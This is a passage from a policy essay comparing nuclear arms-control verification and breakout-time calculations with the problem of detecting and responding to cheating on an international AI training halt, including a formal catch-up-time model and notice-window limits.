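In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had agreed to discuss international control of the technology at the United Nations. A board of five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, drew up a plan for the State Department. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) argued that inspection alone could not stop governments from diverting material out of their own nuclear plants. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines,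 the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium.

A government could still seize the plants on its own soil, and no international guard could prevent that. The plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore aimed to give other states time to respond. An international authority would spread its plants and stocks among countries, so that a seizure gave no state a large lead, and would keep as little bomb-ready material as possible. The consultants estimated that after a seizure a state would need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to influence a war. Other states could use that time to prepare, if necessary with the plants on their own territory.

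International ownership would also make violations easy to recognise. If only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is illegal whatever its purpose. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "red light" because nobody would have to wait for evidence of how its owner meant to use the ore. A halt agreement could get some of the same benefit by banning unregistered chip clusters, since inspectors would not have to work out what the chips were computing.

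The plan never took effect, so nobody tested the one-year estimate. A revised version went to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also said that most people expected the American monopoly to change profoundly within five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb less than three and a half years later. The report had acknowledged that theoretical knowledge might shorten a rival's work by a year or so, but Soviet spies had obtained much more than theoretical knowledge.

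### Iklé's question

A year's warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for RAND, argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the harm from the reaction. He developed the argument in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé doubted that world opinion would do a violator much harm, because memories are short. He thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on bold ones. He also expected that the injured state might care more about other policies than about punishing a violation that had already happened.

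Iklé distinguished restorative responses to treaty violations from punitive ones. A restorative response returns the injured state to the position it would have held without the treaty. This is a weak deterrent, because a violator who is caught ends up no worse off than before the treaty, and one who escapes detection gains an advantage. A punitive response, such as a large military build-up, leaves the violator worse off. But it also costs the injured state money and risks a new arms race, so the violator may doubt that it will happen.

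In an AI halt, the obvious restorative response is to resume training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a formal model of a pause between two AI powers, includes this option for the injured government. Iklé's objection is weaker if both governments think an AI race is dangerous, because the cheating government then loses the safety that the halt provided. The objection still applies in full if the cheating government never believed in the danger and joined for other reasons.

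Roberts considered some of this pessimism out of date by 2001. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with standing bodies to handle complaints, and an American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to shift North Korea's position in the 1990s. But Roberts also described difficulties Iklé had not faced. Iklé wrote mainly about a ban on nuclear tests, where a violation is a distinct event. In biology, the line between permitted and forbidden work is unclear, and allies had come to distrust American evidence about it. A dispute over whether a model has reached a capability trigger would resemble the biological cases more than the test ban.

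### "Timely warning" in American law

By the 1970s the main worry was the plutonium in used reactor fuel. A state can make a bomb much sooner once it has separated the plutonium from the rest of the fuel, through a chemical process called reprocessing. Many U.S. supply agreements let the United States refuse permission to reprocess fuel it had provided.

Under the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, the Secretary of Energy may approve reprocessing at a new plant only if he and the Secretary of State judge that it will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The same test applies to sending more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium to a state without nuclear weapons. They must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion, well before the other state could turn the material into a bomb. For plants that were already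 reprocessing fuel, the Secretary of Energy only has to try to ensure comparable conditions.

The test compares the time to a warning with the time to a bomb, but it specifies no number of days and allows other factors to be considered. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, reached different conclusions in two cases. In an opinion on agreements with Sweden, GAO accepted the executive branch's reading of the standard as legally permissible, noting that the agreements did not involve reprocessing in a state without nuclear weapons. A proposed agreement with Japan did involve such reprocessing, and it gave advance approval for the whole life of the agreement, even for plants that did not yet exist. GAO concluded that this failed the standard.

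The agreement with Japan took effect in 1988 anyway. In *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, Greenberg (2019), a critic of the long-term approvals, describes the standard's history up to 1996 as "systematic dismantling". A government could reasonably trust Japan more than other states, but a halt agreement that only required a response "in good time" would leave its members just as much room to disagree.

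### The IAEA's quantities and deadlines

The IAEA's basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out a state making a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they can exceed what a finished bomb contains. The Nagasaki bomb, for example, held about 6 kg of plutonium.

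The second number is the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. IAEA estimates assume the worst case, in which the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made every non-nuclear part. They exclude transport and final assembly. The agency's traditional goals for detecting a diversion, in the last column, roughly match these times.

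| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

An inspectorate could meet these goals and still give no usable warning. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's guidance that detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time. So if inspectors discover a diversion on the last permitted day, the material may already have been made into metal parts, and if it was metal to begin with, those parts could be three weeks old. The American test is stricter because it requires warning well in advance.

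The worst-case assumptions provide a hidden margin, because a real state would probably still have some plants to build or parts to make. Nobody can say how large that margin is for a particular state. The goals also help deter states, since a government that expects discovery within a month may decide not to start.

### Calculating breakout time

For uranium, the slow step is enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and a weapon normally uses about 90%. Centrifuges raise the concentration by spinning uranium in gas form, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Breakout time is then a division much like the one for a training run:

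breakout time in years = SWU needed ÷ (centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

The work needed depends on the amounts and enrichment levels of the product, the starting uranium and the leftovers:

SWU needed = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, leftovers and starting uranium, and p, t and f are their enrichment levels as fractions. One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. The table gives the work needed to make it from different starting points. The last column assumes 5,060 IR-1s, Iran's oldest centrifuges, each providing 0.9 SWU a year, for a total of about 4,550 SWU a year.

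| Starting enrichment | Uranium needed | Enrichment of leftovers | SWU needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 6,100 kg | 0.3% | 5,360 | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 740 kg | 0.3% | 1,920 | 5 months |
| 20% | 136 kg | 2% | 340 | 27 days |
| 60% | 49 kg | 20% | 62 | 5 days |

Most of the effort in enriching uranium comes at the start, when the plant has to process tonnes of it to remove uranium-238. A state with enough uranium for a bomb at 60% enrichment has done almost 99% of the work needed to enrich it to weapons grade.

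Before the 2015 nuclear deal (the JCPOA), Iran had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium and about 10,000 centrifuges running. Together, those centrifuges could produce 9,000 SWU a year, enough to supply the 1,920 SWU in the second row in 78 days. That fits the breakout time of two to three months that American officials gave at the time. The negotiators wanted to lengthen the breakout time to at least a year.

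The 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran's breakout time to about a year by limiting both its centrifuges and its enriched uranium. Iran could enrich with only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and could keep only 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, enriched to no more than 3.67%. That gas contains 203 kg of uranium, which about 530 separative work units (SWU) would turn into 7.6 kg enriched to 90%. Iran would have had to make the other 20.2 kg needed for a weapon from natural uranium, which takes about 3,890 SWU. The total is about 4,420 SWU, or 354 days of work for the permitted centrifuges.

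Neither limit would have been enough alone. Breakout time would have been five months with the same 5,060 centrifuges but an unlimited stock of enriched uranium, and about six months with the small stock but 10,000 centrifuges.

The one-year figure was approximate. Iran could have broken out in about ten months if it had used more natural uranium and left 0.4% uranium-235 in the waste instead of 0.3%. If each IR-1 centrifuge had produced only 0.75 SWU a year, breakout would have taken 14 months. Under the deal, Iran also had about 1,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type in storage, each several times as productive as an IR-1, and reinstalling them would have cut the time substantially.

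A one-year breakout time left room for the deal's procedures. If inspectors had taken a month to detect a breakout, the 65-day process for restoring UN sanctions would have ended on day 95, leaving about 259 days for the sanctions to work or for governments to consider force. But the limit on centrifuges was due to last only ten years, and President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero by about the thirteenth year.

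Iran's breakout time shrank sooner because the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and Iran then exceeded the deal's limits. By 2024 American officials put the breakout time at one or two weeks. The deal's consultation stage was supposed to end before Iran could break out, but it could take up to 35 days, which was by then longer than the breakout time.

### What the figure leaves out

The breakout calculation covers only sites that outsiders know about. Iran built its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in secret, before others exposed them in 2002 and 2009. A government planning a bomb would have good reason to use a hidden plant instead of a monitored one, and the breakout time of the declared plants would then be irrelevant. Under the 2015 deal, inspectors also monitored uranium production and centrifuge manufacture, so that a secret plant would need secret supplies of uranium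 and centrifuges.

Breakout time also leaves out the time a state needs to make the uranium into metal parts, build the rest of the weapon and find a way to deliver it. Estimates of this extra time for Iran have ranged from a few months to more than a year. It gives other states longer to respond, although they may not know where to aim a response once the uranium has left a known plant.

The time needed to make a single bomb may be the wrong thing to measure, because a government might hesitate to provoke an attack for the sake of one untested weapon. The consultants of 1946 asked how long a state would need to make enough weapons to affect a war, whereas the Iranian breakout estimate covers only the material for a first weapon.

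The largest omission from breakout time is the political decision to build a weapon. Breakout time measures what a state could do once it decides, and is no evidence that it has decided. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon, although it could have enriched enough uranium for one in about a week. Japan has more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, around a thousand significant quantities, and hardly anyone expects it to build a bomb.

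Since the attacks of June 2025, the inputs needed to estimate Iran's breakout time have also been unavailable. Inspectors could not verify the stock of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about nine bombs on the assumptions in the table, and did not know whether all of it was still usable. Nor could they count the surviving centrifuges, and they had lacked full access to centrifuge manufacturing since 2021. If one hidden group of 170 advanced machines survived, at 5 SWU a year each, it could enrich enough uranium for a first bomb in about 27 days. If none survived, Iran would first have to build some, which could take far longer. The estimate depends too heavily on whether centrifuges survived to guide the choice of a deadline.

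### Nuclear quantities and their AI counterparts

The terms of the breakout calculation have rough equivalents in the case of State B's developer.

| Nuclear term | Closest AI equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of enriched uranium | Compute already spent on a checkpoint | A checkpoint can be copied |
| Enrichment capacity (SWU a year) | Usable chips (FLOP a day) | Chips have many legal uses, and their number is growing |
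| Significant quantity | Capability trigger | No agreed value |
| Breakout time | Time to finish the forbidden model | Falls as chips and algorithms improve |

The nuclear comparison works best for hardware. Inspectors can count chips, as they count centrifuges, and few companies can make either. Both contribute nothing until somebody installs them, powers them and connects them together. A cap on usable chips would lengthen State B's training run, as the cap on centrifuges lengthened Iran's breakout time.

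The IAEA's distinction between abrupt and protracted diversion also applies to AI compute. In an abrupt diversion, a state takes a significant quantity at once, and inspectors look for this with frequent checks. In a protracted diversion, it takes small amounts over a long period and hides them within measurement error, and inspectors look for this by balancing the accounts over a longer period. A developer that turns a whole cluster over to forbidden training resembles the abrupt case. One that skims 0.5% of its chip-hours, which over two months is enough for a run at MIRI's proposed limit, resembles the protracted case, and frequent visits might never reveal it.

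Experts dispute whether 25 kg is the right figure for the significant quantity, but physics limits how far they can disagree, and the same figure applies to every state. The parties to an AI halt would have nothing comparable to settle disputes over a threshold, whether they limited compute or capability.

A limit on compute would also weaken as algorithms improved. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year. If the significant quantity shrank at that rate, it would fall from 25 kg to about 8 kg in one year and below 3 kg in two. Barnard and colleagues expected some change of this kind in 1946, warning that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed". They wanted the international authority to do its own research so that it could keep moving the line.

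Growing chip stocks shorten the time further. At the growth rates given earlier, State B's 145-day run would take about 41 days on next year's frontier cluster. If algorithms also became three times as efficient, it would take about two weeks. These estimates assume a halt would slow neither trend. That is pessimistic, since the treaty could cap chip production and fewer researchers would be working on training methods. Gan builds growing compute into the model of a pause and finds that the response window shrinks even while both sides comply.

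The comparison breaks down more completely because AI models can be copied. Inspectors can detect when uranium has been removed from a store because some is missing, but copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place. A developer can also run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow, whereas a state needs another 25 kg of uranium for each additional bomb.

Rivals also have less time to respond after breakout in AI than in the nuclear case. A state with enough enriched uranium for a weapon still needs months to build one, which gives its opponents extra time that the breakout estimate doesn't count. An AI developer can start using a newly trained model the same day, so the breakout estimate for AI may cover nearly all the time available.

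### Nuclear verification as a model

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well inspectors had detected nuclear violations and asked whether an AI treaty could copy their methods. One rule he considered, effectively a capability trigger, would stop a training run once the model reached a set level of skill at cyberattacks on an objective test.

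Baker identifies three nuclear verification systems as the strongest, and none has a known major failure: IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol, the American and Russian checks on each other's missiles, and the sensor network that detects nuclear tests. They have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, so the record is encouraging but limited, and it would not include violations that nobody detected. The IAEA's older system concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. In those cases, others discovered the programme or the state abandoned it before it produced a bomb.

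Baker concludes that the problems of checking AI chips could be reduced to ones that nuclear inspectors have already managed, if governments prepare. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to verify what chips are doing without exposing trade or military secrets. The Oxford report on verification, published two years later, still expected that to take about five years. Baker's conclusion also covers only large-scale training on specialised chips, and he does not examine Iklé's concern, which was whether governments would act on what inspectors found.

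He also recommends beginning with an incomplete system that has the legal authority to expand quickly. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, and governments tightened the IAEA's rules after they learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb. They had time because the 1991 war and the inspections that followed had interrupted Iraq's programme. An AI treaty could not count on a similar interruption, so its members would have to strengthen the checks before the first serious violation.

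## How long a rival needs to catch up, and why that time shortens

A state that cheats on an AI halt hopes to overtake the one that has stopped. Breakout time concerns only a single state, so catch-up time is a better measure of this threat. Catch-up time is how long a trailing programme needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculated in November 2026 how quickly it shrinks during a pause that both sides obey.

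### Own research and diffusion

The model has a leader and a follower, and the follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month. Diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. Knowledge might spread when the follower reads the leader's papers, hires its engineers, steals its code or trains on its models' answers. Diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy.

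Let a be the capability that the follower's own research adds each month, δ the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and G the gap. Once the leader stops, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap is G₀ on the day of the halt, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Write u for δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research on the day of the halt. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

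T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Nobody can observe a or δ directly. Gan infers them from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. The first is that the follower is four to eight months behind, and the second is that it would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. A follower that is keeping pace moves at speed a + δG₀, so its lag in months is G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag leaves an expression that contains only u:

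T* ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

For a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9. Diffusion therefore supplied 3.9 parts in 4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress before the halt. The value of δ is ln(4.9) ÷ 12, or about 0.132, so copying closes roughly 13% of the gap each month. With these values, the chase goes as follows:

| Months since the leader stopped | Share of the gap left | Follower's speed compared with the start |
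|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six months to close the rest. A leader that is six months ahead can therefore stop for more than six months before the follower catches up.

The inferred share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion depends heavily on the length of the lead. If catching up takes 12 months, diffusion must supply 94% of that progress when the lead is four months, and 58% when it is eight. The 12 months is itself a judgement, so the 80% figure follows from the assumptions and does not measure how much anyone copies.

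A leader can lengthen the catch-up time by protecting its methods, which slows their diffusion to the follower, or by restricting the follower's access to chips, which slows the follower's own research. With a six-month lead, cutting either diffusion or the follower's own research by 10% adds about 0.6 months. In a more detailed simulation, Gan finds that halving the diffusion rate raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

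### Why an obeyed pause uses up the time

The formula assumes that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, but a country that stops training frontier models may keep buying chips. Gan's more detailed version allows for this by assuming that compute doubles every six months, a little slower than the fivefold yearly growth Epoch AI found for frontier training. It also assumes diminishing returns, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace of research. The follower's research capacity therefore doubles each year.

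While both sides obey a pause, neither side's best model improves and the visible lead stays at six months. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has the same gap to close as on the first day, but twice the research capacity.

| Month of the pause in which cheating starts | Follower's research capacity | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 months |
| 6 | 1.4 | 10.25 months |
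| 12 | 2 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 2.8 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 4 | 5.74 months |

The simple formula gives similar answers. Doubling the follower's own research halves u and cuts the catch-up time to about 8.2 months. Quadrupling it cuts the time to about 5.1 months. Doubling research capacity cuts the catch-up time by less than half because much of the follower's early progress comes from copying, which in the model does not depend on the follower's chips.

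Inspections that were adequate when the treaty began can therefore become too slow without anyone breaking a rule. In Gan's example, a follower starts cheating in month 12 of a two-year pause, and inspectors find out ten months later. That would have been soon enough at the start of the pause, but the follower had overtaken the leader more than a month before they found out. Officials who compared the two countries' best models every year would see the same gap each time and might wrongly conclude that they still had as long to respond.

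How quickly a rival's catch-up time shortens depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. A treaty that also froze that stock would stop the catch-up time from shortening, at least until researchers found more efficient algorithms.

### What monitoring has to achieve

Even when a timely response is possible, the monitoring it requires may cost more than the governments are willing to pay. Gan models this as a game between two governments. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret.

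More monitoring makes it more likely that inspectors will find a secret programme in any given month. If they find it within the response window, the injured government restarts its own programme and the two race. If they find it later or never, the cheat keeps its advantage. Gan gives each outcome a value, the same for both governments:

| Outcome for a government | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
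| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 0.6 |

A government that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it is discovered in time. If the chance of discovery in time is about 32%, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying. Deterrence can therefore work even when detection is far from certain. But monitoring at that level would give little protection against a government that cheated anyway, since it would succeed 68% of the time.

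As the response window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance of discovery at 32%, and faster inspection costs more. Each government gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. With Gan's assumed costs, both governments reach this limit when the window falls to 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on any monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

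A delay between the finding and the response shortens the window further:

| Delay after a finding | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which cooperation is supportable | The same, if monitoring costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 month | 7.89 months | 14.8 | 30.6 |
| 2 months | 8.89 months | 10.9 | 25.4 |

Gan treats the delay as the time the injured government needs to restart its programme. A duty to give notice and consult before restarting would lengthen it. Even if the restart itself took no time, a 60-day consultation would add about two months and move the last supportable date from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

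Each month of waiting shortens the workable life of the agreement by about four months, because a rival's catch-up time falls by roughly a quarter of a month each month. With the Vienna Convention's three-month notice, the agreement would stay workable until about month 7, based on interpolation between Gan's figures. A wait of more than about five months would make the agreement unworkable from the first day.

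If monitoring cost half as much as assumed, an agreement with a two-month consultation delay would last longer than one at the full cost with no delay. If it cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible even without a delay. The parties could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let each other check it. Gan estimates that this would make cooperation more valuable and, with no delay, extend it to month 25.5.

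### A rival with equal compute

The follower in the main example takes a long time to close the last part of the gap because it depends on copying, and its own research is as slow as if it had only 1.7% of the leader's compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up from six months behind in 4.4 months, even if it copied nothing. It would need less than six months because it would have more compute than the leader had when making the same progress.

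Deterring this rival takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the assumed cost the two governments could not reach an agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, they would need a catch-up time of only 3.45 months. That would leave about one month for notice, consultation and restarting, so a 60-day consultation alone would be too long. A follower with half the leader's compute and no diffusion catches up in six months, which is still too fast for an agreement at the assumed cost.

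If the two sides also have equally capable models, any secret progress immediately puts the side that cheats ahead. How long cooperation can be sustained then depends on how large a lead is decisive. It can be sustained until month 12.4 if the cheating side needs 12 months' worth of full-speed progress to win, but not at any point if six months' worth is enough.

### What the dates depend on

Gan warns that these dates are from an example and don't predict how long a treaty would last. The values that the governments place on survival and control aren't based on evidence, and the monitoring costs are also illustrative. Some inputs matter much more than others. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the last date would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If AI took twice as long to advance from automating programming to surpassing human scientists, the last date would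 move only to month 19.1. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, then checked the output. Readers can easily confirm the catch-up formula by hand, but not the simulations.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. In the model, nobody makes a false accusation or has to persuade a doubtful ally, so consultation has a downside but no benefit. A drafter therefore needs to weigh the loss of four months for every month of delay against the number of mistaken restarts that talks would prevent, which the model cannot estimate.

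Being overtaken may not decide the race either. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, the follower passes the leader's frozen level, but in Gan's calibration the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The follower slows down once it is in front because it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. The response window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. It might be if the follower could use its better models for cyberattacks or weapons research before the leader moved ahead again.

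The threat to restart is also a weak point, which bears on Iklé's question of what happens after detection. The values in the game assume milder risks than the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the model. In that scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and a 36-month pause, if obeyed, carries about 2%. At those odds, a leader that discovered cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so the threat would not deter cheating. A race becomes safe enough to make the threat believable only after about six months of safety research. Cooperation can then be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

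A much lower risk doesn't help, because the governments then gain less from pausing. If full-speed development by the leader carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the governments almost immediately stop being willing to pay for the monitoring. An agreement enforced by the threat of a race works only if both governments fear the race enough to pay for monitoring, but not so much that neither would start one.

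### When AGI seems close

In Gan's model, the time a rival needs to catch up shortens as chips accumulate, whatever the governments believe. In RAND's model of two rival states, deterrence weakens when the rivals come to believe that AGI is near. A surprisingly capable AI system could suddenly convince them of this, even if neither had added any chips. Both could happen during the same pause.

In RAND's model, a state that fears suffering in a catastrophe it causes has some reason not to cheat. But only detection can deter a state from cheating purely to reach AGI first. Once AGI seems imminent, the only deterrent left may be a penalty tied to what happens after AGI arrives.

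One penalty for cheating might be the loss of a promised share in the economic benefits. Sytsma and Moon recommend that governments develop these arrangements early, while ordinary punishment can still reinforce them. It is hard to see who would enforce such a penalty against the only state with AGI, so these arrangements look more useful when a cheat expects its rivals to catch up soon.

RAND's advice on monitoring fits Gan's results. Restraint depends on whichever state finds it more burdensome to open its AI industry to inspection, so a government may gain by helping its rival build a system of oversight. Shared monitoring platforms and methods that protect trade secrets would reduce that burden, and in Gan's example less burdensome monitoring allows for consultation. But if each state doubts that the other will open up, both may stay closed even if both would prefer restraint.

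### Chips that accumulate under Plan A

In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to hold back software progress and delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040, but they keep building data centres. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that these data centres would make a race much faster if the deal failed.

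The objection concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress accelerates. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore run 25 times as fast if the deal collapsed in 2033, and take about two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times as fast and take a day or less.

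Gan's assumptions are milder, with research speeding up about threefold for each tenfold increase in compute. Even so, if the follower's compute grew ten-thousandfold while the leader stood still, the simple formula would cut a 12-month catch-up time to about nine days. Both calculations extend rough rules far beyond any observed conditions.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that research needs more than compute. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, extra chips do not shorten the week. This is a good reason to doubt that a year of progress could fit into a day. It weakens the worry about notice periods less, because even a 60-fold speed-up would fit a year of progress into about six days.

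Forethought adds that banned algorithms would accumulate along with chips. Under Plan A, companies must publish new algorithms, and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A cheat could adopt all the banned ones at once. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also gain enough compute and know-how to start an intelligence explosion, so governments would have more potential cheats to watch.

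The AI Futures Project considered the problem before it published the plan. Zvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the scenario responds to it both directly and through the arrangement that lets each side destroy the other's chips. The project also argues that building more compute has benefits. With plenty of it, developers can reach a given level of ability using large models that reason in readable text, and avoid more efficient designs whose reasoning is hidden. Guards and inspectors can keep chips out of secret projects more easily than they can stop an algorithm from leaking.

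The authors accept that the chip stockpile could leave the world worse off than no slowdown at all if governments had not prepared to disable it. Members of their team estimate a roughly 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. Their reply therefore depends heavily on whether governments would disable the chips when needed, which Forethought doubts.

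How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without Plan A. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little harm. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, the stockpile could create a new danger.

Forethought leans towards doing the opposite at first, freezing the stock of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if needed, whereas destroying a huge and profitable stock would be much harder. But better software would leak to secret projects, and Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall. For a treaty with a notice period, freezing the chips has the stronger case, because growing compute is what shortens the response window in Gan's model.

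Plan A would also bring the United States and China closer to the equal-compute case, in which there is least time for talks. By Forethought's account, the US share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. China would also have full access to published algorithms.

### How far China is behind

Most estimates published in 2026 put the leading Chinese models between three and nine months behind the American ones, so Gan's six-month lead is a reasonable starting point. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute judged that, on cybersecurity tasks, the best Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download) matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

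The gap may have widened again since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate from Mozilla of three to six months, and one from Epoch AI of six to seven months, which compared the Chinese model GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5. It reports that the gap could reach nine months because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made their models harder to copy.

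The copying is mainly distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it. If the accusation is right, distillation is a real example of Gan's diffusion, but the recent restrictions are a poor test of how much it matters because access to chips tightened at about the same time.

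Differences in test scores are a poor measure of how many months a rival is behind. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of scores on LiveBench, a set of AI tests. DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. On another index, cited by Tom's Hardware, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, which makes the Chinese score 28% lower. Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times notes that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, as American companies released newer models.

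All these comparisons use released models. A developer's best model may be unreleased, like the three that METR's evaluators learned about at Anthropic, so the real lead could be longer or shorter than the public one.

The uncertainty greatly affects how much delay an agreement could tolerate. If 80% of the follower's progress still comes from diffusion, catch-up time is twice the lead, or eight months for a four-month lead and 18 for a nine-month lead. Gan's example requires a catch-up time of at least 6.89 months at the start of the pause. A four-month lead would therefore leave about one month for notice, consultation and restarting, and a nine-month lead would leave about 11.

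The equal-compute case does not describe the United States and China today. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, claims that democracies have a substantial lead in compute. In an older estimate, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put US compute at about five times China's.

National totals can mislead because a rival's speed depends on how much compute a single project can use. The AI Futures Project put OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5% to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. A Chinese state programme that pooled the whole country's 8% could have about as much compute as OpenAI. If State B's government pooled its country's compute during a consultation, State A would face a much faster rival than the one it had measured.

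Gan's model assumes that the follower advances at full speed, but China's government may not plan to. Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI but wanted to use AI throughout industry and public services.

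## Choosing the length of a notice window

A notice window must give governments enough time to check whether an accusation is true, but end early enough for a response to work. Drafters can roughly estimate both limits, and in some cases no window satisfies both.

### The longest window that still allows a response

Under Gan's condition for a timely response, the detection delay and the implementation delay together must be shorter than the catch-up time. Adding the notice window and a margin for error gives the upper limit:

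notice window < catch-up time − detection delay − implementation delay − safety margin

Suppose inspectors take three months to discover a secret programme, and the injured government then takes two months to restart its own. The table subtracts these five months, but not the safety margin, from the catch-up times in Gan's examples. A negative number means the response would come too late even with no consultation.

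| Who cheats | Months left at the start of the pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower whose own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace (main example) | 7.0 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Follower whose own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace | 4.1 | 0.9 | −1.5 |
| Follower with as much compute as the leader | −0.6 | −2.6 | −3.8 |
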